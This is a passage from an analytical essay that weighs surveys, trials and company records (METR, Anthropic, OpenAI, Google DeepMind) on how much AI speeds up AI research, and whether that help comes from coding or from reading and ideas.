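Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent to METR's survey estimated a gain of 1.3 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes AI R&D 1.16 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.1 to 1.2 that AI 2027 had reported. The two surveys may therefore describe much the same gain, even though METR's figure is for a person and AI 2027's is for a company. But they covered different people, and METR's sample is far from random. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and more than a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students.

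### Anthropic's fourfold gain

The highest figure comes from a poll of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That wording excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but includes extra tasks within an ordinary project, such as building an elaborate dashboard. The poll also measured output rather than value, so the fourfold figure is probably more comparable with the threefold increase in speed in METR's survey than with the 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value.

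Anthropic had earlier asked 16 staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. According to a comment under the Redwood Research post on Mythos, their estimates ranged from a 30 per cent gain to a 700 per cent gain, with a median of 100 per cent (twice the productivity) and a mean of 152 per cent. With so few people, one or two very high answers can shift the mean a long way, and the change from 2 times with Opus 4.6 to 4 times with Mythos can't safely be read as a doubling.

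When Greenblatt wrote the Redwood Research post, Anthropic had not published the wording of the poll. He complained that outsiders couldn't tell what staff had estimated, how long they had spent on it, or how much management believed the result. He thought it very unlikely that the figure meant serial labour acceleration, but if it did, he would move his median date for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years. His own guess for the acceleration was 1.55x, with 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5x than 4x.

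Greenblatt gives no calculation for 1.55 and calls it a low-confidence guess, so it is hardly better evidence than the poll. His argument about method is stronger. He would rather question employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than poll a representative sample, and METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers. Anthropic itself expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than respondents reported, because many of them may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

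Kwa's July 2026 analysis of Anthropic's code suggests why people who see a lot of new code might overrate its value. Kwa considers wordy code, barely useful code, and the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. In one case, researchers split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI made the first 23 times as fast to write and the second 2.8 times as fast. Total code rises eightfold, but a researcher's useful output rises only 2.5-fold, because research needs both kinds of code and work other than coding. Allowing for wordiness as well lowers Kwa's range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

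People's enjoyment of coding with AI could also distort the surveys. Someone who enjoyed an afternoon of coding that looked productive might sincerely report a large gain, even though the project needed them to spend that time thinking.

### Faster by feel, slower by the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured how wrong such impressions can be. At METR's invitation, 16 developers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

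The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent). Earlier predictions were for a gain of 24 to 40 per cent, according to the Complex Systems podcast interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

The trial used AI from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown doesn't describe the AI in use today. The error in people's judgement is still relevant, because METR knows of no other study that collected both estimates and measurements of the same thing from the same people. The developers believed that tasks with AI had taken about two thirds as long as they really had. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion, their estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This correction is only illustrative, because Kwa attributes part of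 the trial's result to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, a problem that Anthropic's staff don't have.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By early 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| New | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

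Both intervals include zero effect, and METR also considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Developers who rely on AI increasingly refused to join, because they would have to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Those who did join often withheld the tasks on which AI would help most. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

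Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take four hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a speedup of almost 1.5 times. If the developer leaves the long task out of a trial of AI's effect on speed, the trial will show no speedup.

Some developers also abandoned tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably higher than its estimates.

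METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January. It estimated time savings of a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave the agent. Because people choose which tasks to give it, METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Nearly every survey answer falls between the trial's estimates and these, so the measurements do little to show which answers are right.

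### Reading, synthesis and ideas

None of the speedup figures for AI researchers separates the thinking part of research from coding. METR asked its 349 respondents how they divide their working time and how much they use AI for each activity, but it hasn't published a breakdown. Those answers could supply some of the time shares that task-based models lack. The answers would need cleaning first, because time allocations that couldn't add up were by far the most common problem in the data.

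Becker and colleagues' 2025 trial broke down developers' time using labels on 143 hours of screen recordings. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Tasks still took longer overall with AI, so a fall in reading time is not by itself evidence of faster work.

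The closest survey evidence on reading comes from outside AI research. In Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and Usage of LLMs among U.S. Tech Workers* (2025), American technology workers rated language models as more useful for searching, explaining and writing than for technical work such as coding. Yet they reported an overall productivity gain of only about 1.22 times. Rethink Priorities suggests that part of the appeal is reduced mental effort rather than saved time. A researcher who finds a summary less tiring than the paper might value the tool highly without getting any more done.

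Interviews cover ideas in more detail, but mostly through predictions. All eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected AI to automate implementation, such as coding and debugging, over the next five years, rather than the work of forming hypotheses or analysing results. One thought AI that only assisted people could raise their productivity by 20 to 50 per cent at most, and called even that optimistic. Owen reports no estimate of how much AI might help with studying other people's work.

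One of these interviews also shows how automated coding can make results harder to interpret. If an agent tests a new architecture and reports that it failed, the researcher can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. Researchers who wrote the code themselves had a better chance of knowing. They may therefore lose some of the time saved on coding to sorting out doubtful results, until AI is reliable enough or can help with the checking.

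A year later, researchers were thinking more about what AI would automate after coding. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path from coding tools to agents that handle parts of a project, and then to AI that does whole projects. One frontier-lab scientist thought that a model excellent at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". If that is right, there may be only a short period in which coding is automated and research judgement isn't. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of the 25 who agreed to take part had worked on the subject or came through personal recommendations.

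Thinking gets the most credit in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, for which five researchers imagined AI that could do all AI R&D. They expected a shortage of compute for experiments to hold progress back, but thought AI could learn much more from the same compute by designing better experiments, finding better research directions and choosing better between projects. They roughly guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. They described help with thinking mainly as a way to save compute rather than researchers' hours, which is also how models of research taste treat it.

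At Anthropic, staff mostly credit AI with carrying out ideas. One wrote in an internal discussion that "humans have ideas", which the models then implement, test and evaluate about ten times as fast as before. In a separate survey of 18 people, respondents said Mythos Preview's weaknesses included taste, checking its own work and managing a vague week-long task. Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

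It is tempting to estimate the help with thinking by subtraction. Kwa's simplest calculation gives a gain of 2.83 from coding alone, with coding taking half of researchers' time. If the total gain were 4, as in Anthropic's poll, AI would also have to make the other half of the work twice as fast, since

√8 × √2 = 4.

Kwa takes the poll as a sign that AI helps with more than code. But if the poll overstates the gain as much as the 2025 developers did, the total is about 2.7, and coding accounts for all of it. Greenblatt guesses that AI makes work 1.55 times as fast overall and research engineering 1.75 times as fast. These guesses imply that other work is about 1.37 times as fast if engineering takes half of the time, and 1.08 times if it takes three quarters. By this method, AI could be doing anything from not speeding up thinking at all to doubling its speed, and most of that range comes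 from errors in the other numbers. Asking researchers directly about each activity would be a better start.

### Would matching top researchers triple the pace?

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much faster AI progress would become if AI could do research as well as people. They surveyed 8 experts, who had done technical AI research or forecast AI progress, and 10 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

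The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. That would be three times the earlier pace.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR takes the second row as a sign that seeing AI succeed at such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the two groups. The superforecasters changed their forecasts a lot, but the experts hardly changed theirs, which is odd if they thought automated research was the most likely route to a threefold pace. Some experts may have already expected AI to manage such projects, so the assumption gave them little new information.

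The experts' forecasts changed far more when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold pace was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Assuming superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to either group's forecasts. Many participants already expected such scores by 2027, and one objected that the tasks don't capture novelty and open-ended planning well.

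No participant had to estimate the effect of AI that improves people's reading or ideas while they stay in charge. But both groups saw only about a one-in-five chance that the pace would triple even if AI beat people at month-long projects, so they would presumably expect less from a good literature tool. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some participants seem to have understood the terms differently.

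The last two-year period that counts in the pilot runs from January 2027 to the end of 2028. METR's October 2026 estimate put Anthropic at about twice its historical pace.

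## Records from inside AI companies

Unlike surveys, company records don't depend on people remembering last month or imagining it without AI. But most of them track how much researchers use AI rather than how much faster research goes, which is much harder to measure.

### Who leads the work at Anthropic

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it for people to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. Anthropic puts Claude's share of merged code in May 2026 at over 80 per cent. It thinks this figure is conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes automatically generated files.

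By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. The filing also said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting code. If they aren't, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and useful research is very unlikely to have grown as much.

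In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first part uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale.

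In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervised. No work was fully autonomous, but over 90 per cent involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

Such a steep rise may partly reflect where the scale's thresholds are set. If 30 of a lab's 100 kinds of task were just below the AI-led level and none had reached it, a slightly better model could raise the AI-led share from zero to 30 per cent while barely changing researchers' days. The task list dates from July, so it leaves out anything people did in February but had stopped doing by then. Claude was also grading Claude, although Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

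The relevance of the 26 per cent to the thinking part of research depends on which tasks it includes. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. In one of its regular tests, Anthropic has Claude speed up the training code for a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People set the goal and the scoring method in advance, so the test covers only execution.

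Data from Claude Code users in general, not just Anthropic's staff, show a similar division. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude therefore made almost a third of the planning decisions, so some help with thinking occurs during coding sessions. A model that separates coding from ideation would count that help as coding.

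Anthropic also reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Better ranking of these could therefore help the company a lot, while more suggestions would add little.

### What OpenAI's agents do

At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median user's usage came to more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $140,000 over a working year. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000 a day. Until June, agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, though an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's.

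OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list of R&D tasks, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

That fraction probably understates how much agents help with thinking, because OpenAI counted output tokens. Advice to cancel an experiment might take fifty tokens, while the code to run it takes fifty thousand. Reading is even harder to measure this way, since an agent that reads forty papers and returns a one-page summary may output little more than that page. Counting hours gives thinking little weight for the same reason.

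The records also contain some signs of faster work. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. Researchers asked colleagues for technical support less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. But over the preceding six months, people still steered the work, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

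There is little on ideas beyond general statements. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues quote company descriptions from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covers February and March. OpenAI described using agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models". Google listed research ideation, coding and technical design as work that almost always involves AI, "to different degrees depending on the task". That description would cover both a researcher who asks a chatbot for ten project titles and one who lets it set the research agenda.

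### Heavy use with different results

If heavy use of AI reliably sped up progress, companies that use it heavily should all have accelerated. Their reports differ.

| Company | Use of AI | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI R&D in August 2026 | About twice the earlier pace, by METR's estimate |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-days for each human workday in August 2026 | Staff have the impression of faster progress, but OpenAI gives no figure |
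| Google DeepMind | AI wrote most production code by October 2026 | No significant speed-up reported in October |

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. Decrypt also reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

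Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed in seven weeks, or the two statements may rest on different measures. Both could also be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because AI could then supply a large part of a company's progress while only keeping the pace from falling. A research progress multiplier would count that contribution even though the pace hadn't changed.

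Anthropic's code output, by contrast, is roughly in line with its acceleration. Kwa's simplest method estimates the productivity gain as the square root of the increase in code, so eight times the code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and 45 times the code makes them 6.7 times as productive. The formula in the Redwood Research post on Mythos converts these gains into AI progress at 1.5 and 2.2 times the normal speed. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's contribution, 1.7 times, falls between the two. Faster coding alone could therefore account for AI's whole contribution, without any help with reading or ideas. But Kwa thinks much of the extra code is wordy or barely useful, and if that code is discounted, other kinds of help could account for some of the contribution.

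### The jump at Mythos Preview

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of model improvement has roughly doubled comes mainly from a capability trend, and people disagree about how to interpret it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

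Results from public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. *Over eight months of progress in two* connects that jump with leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus ones. A much larger model may score higher simply because it took more compute to train. The next model wouldn't repeat the jump unless it were larger by a similar factor, so progress could slow again.

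The title of that post gives a rough idea of how much such a jump could explain. Eight months of progress in two is six months more than usual. If everything else stayed on trend, Anthropic would have made eighteen months of progress in the year from October 2025, a pace of 1.5. A pace of 1.9 requires almost eleven extra months, so the jump would account for a little over half of the acceleration. Its effect would also shrink over time, and the average pace over two years would be 1.25.

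The best evidence against a single jump comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public data could fit such a jump, but says that adding the internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Progress seems to have stayed fast after Mythos Preview. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, which saw data on training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

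The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic optimises more for the benchmarks it uses internally and so inflates its scores.

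Anthropic's own view was closer to METR's than its public statements suggested. The public version of an August document said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

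But the trend can't show which kind of help mattered, because better experiments and faster code both raise the same score. Most of the tasks used to measure it have clear answers, so it may also not reflect slower progress on open-ended work.

### The chatbot years

AI's help with thinking would be easier to separate from its help with coding in a period when AI could discuss research but did little of the coding. At Anthropic, that period was roughly 2023 to early 2025. Staff used chatbots for parts of their work, such as writing short pieces of code that they then copied into an editor. Anyone could also paste a paper into a chatbot and ask for a summary or a list of objections.

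AI progress sped up during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, and cites a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both accelerations began before coding agents were in wide use.

Chatbots are an unlikely cause of the sudden change in April 2024, because they had been improving gradually since well before then. Epoch AI points to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That explanation doesn't fit the date exactly, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The episode also gives reason for caution about the later trend at Anthropic, since it shows that a new training method can nearly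 double the pace with little help from AI.

Chatbots could easily have had a modest effect that doesn't show in this record. In the invented team's example, help with reading and ideas made AI progress at most 1.09 times as fast. Over two years, that adds about two months of progress, which nobody could detect next to a 90 per cent acceleration. A very large effect is harder to reconcile with the estimates that a few frontier researchers gave AI 2027 at the end of this period. They said that all AI assistance together made algorithmic progress 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

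The chatbots of those years also gave poor advice by today's standards. GPT-4's efficiency on TasteVal was about one eightieth of Claude Opus 5.5's. The record therefore suggests that weak help with thinking didn't transform AI research before coding was automated, but it is weak evidence of what today's models would have done in a lab where people still wrote the code.

Nobody can observe that case, because better tools for both kinds of work arrived at almost the same time. In December 2024, Google released Deep Research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with references. OpenAI released a tool also called Deep Research in early February 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude Code as a research preview later that month. OpenAI released its Codex agent in May.

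Company-wide productivity totals don't show how much of a gain came from coding agents and how much from literature tools. If a lab's researchers became twice as productive between early 2025 and early 2026, coding agents might have made them 1.9 times as productive and literature tools 1.05 times, or the figures might be 1.6 and 1.25. Both pairs multiply to about 2, so the totals fit them equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help much, because each new model improves both kinds of tool at once. The tools also overlap, since coding agents read documentation and papers while they work.

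The effects may also take different amounts of time to appear. Faster coding shows up in the same week's merged code, but a paper that someone read in 2024 might lead to an experiment in 2025, when coding agents were spreading. Even a careful comparison of the two years would then attribute some of the benefit of reading to the agents. Staff studies don't provide a clean baseline either. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work, but in August 2025, when tools for both coding and reading were already available.

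### Measures that could separate the effects

Chan and colleagues proposed measures in March 2026 that would help, though they designed them mainly to track automation and oversight. The most relevant is software that classifies what is on researchers' screens and records how they divide their time. It has separate categories for literature review, writing code, analysing results, and designing experiments and forming hypotheses. Prompting AI and checking its output are separate too, so the records would show time spent checking summaries as well as time saved on reading.

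Such records would replace the guessed time shares in task-based models, but they wouldn't reveal the speed-ups by themselves. In the invented team, reading takes 10 per cent of the time before AI and becomes five times faster with it. If the team needs its tasks in fixed proportions, reading falls to about 2 per cent of its time. In the Cobb-Douglas case, reading stays at 10 per cent because people read five times as much, so the software would record no change. Researchers also do some of their best thinking away from a screen, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

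A companion survey would ask how many hours AI saves on each kind of task, including literature review. Together with the time records, the answers could show whether people used the saved time to read more or to do something else. The survey would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports, and might miss tasks that researchers no longer consider part of their job.

Neither measure records whether AI improves decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest a questionnaire for each high-stakes choice, such as which training run to scale up or how to share compute between teams. Staff would say whether AI had proposed the options, synthesised the evidence, or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. The questionnaire comes closest to measuring the help that research-taste models count, but it would show only AI's influence on a decision, not whether the decision was good. Researchers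 might also play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

Chan and colleagues also want more trials that compare people with AI, people alone and AI alone, on tasks beyond software engineering. A company could run a simple version by giving half of its teams a new literature tool three months before the rest, while everyone kept the same coding agents. The difference between the groups would come from the tool, but with few teams, only a large difference would be detectable.

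Some of the most useful data are also the hardest to publish. Chan and colleagues rate the staff survey as low in sensitivity but the decision questionnaire as high, because its answers could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that companies report such data confidentially to governments, which could combine them into figures for the whole industry.
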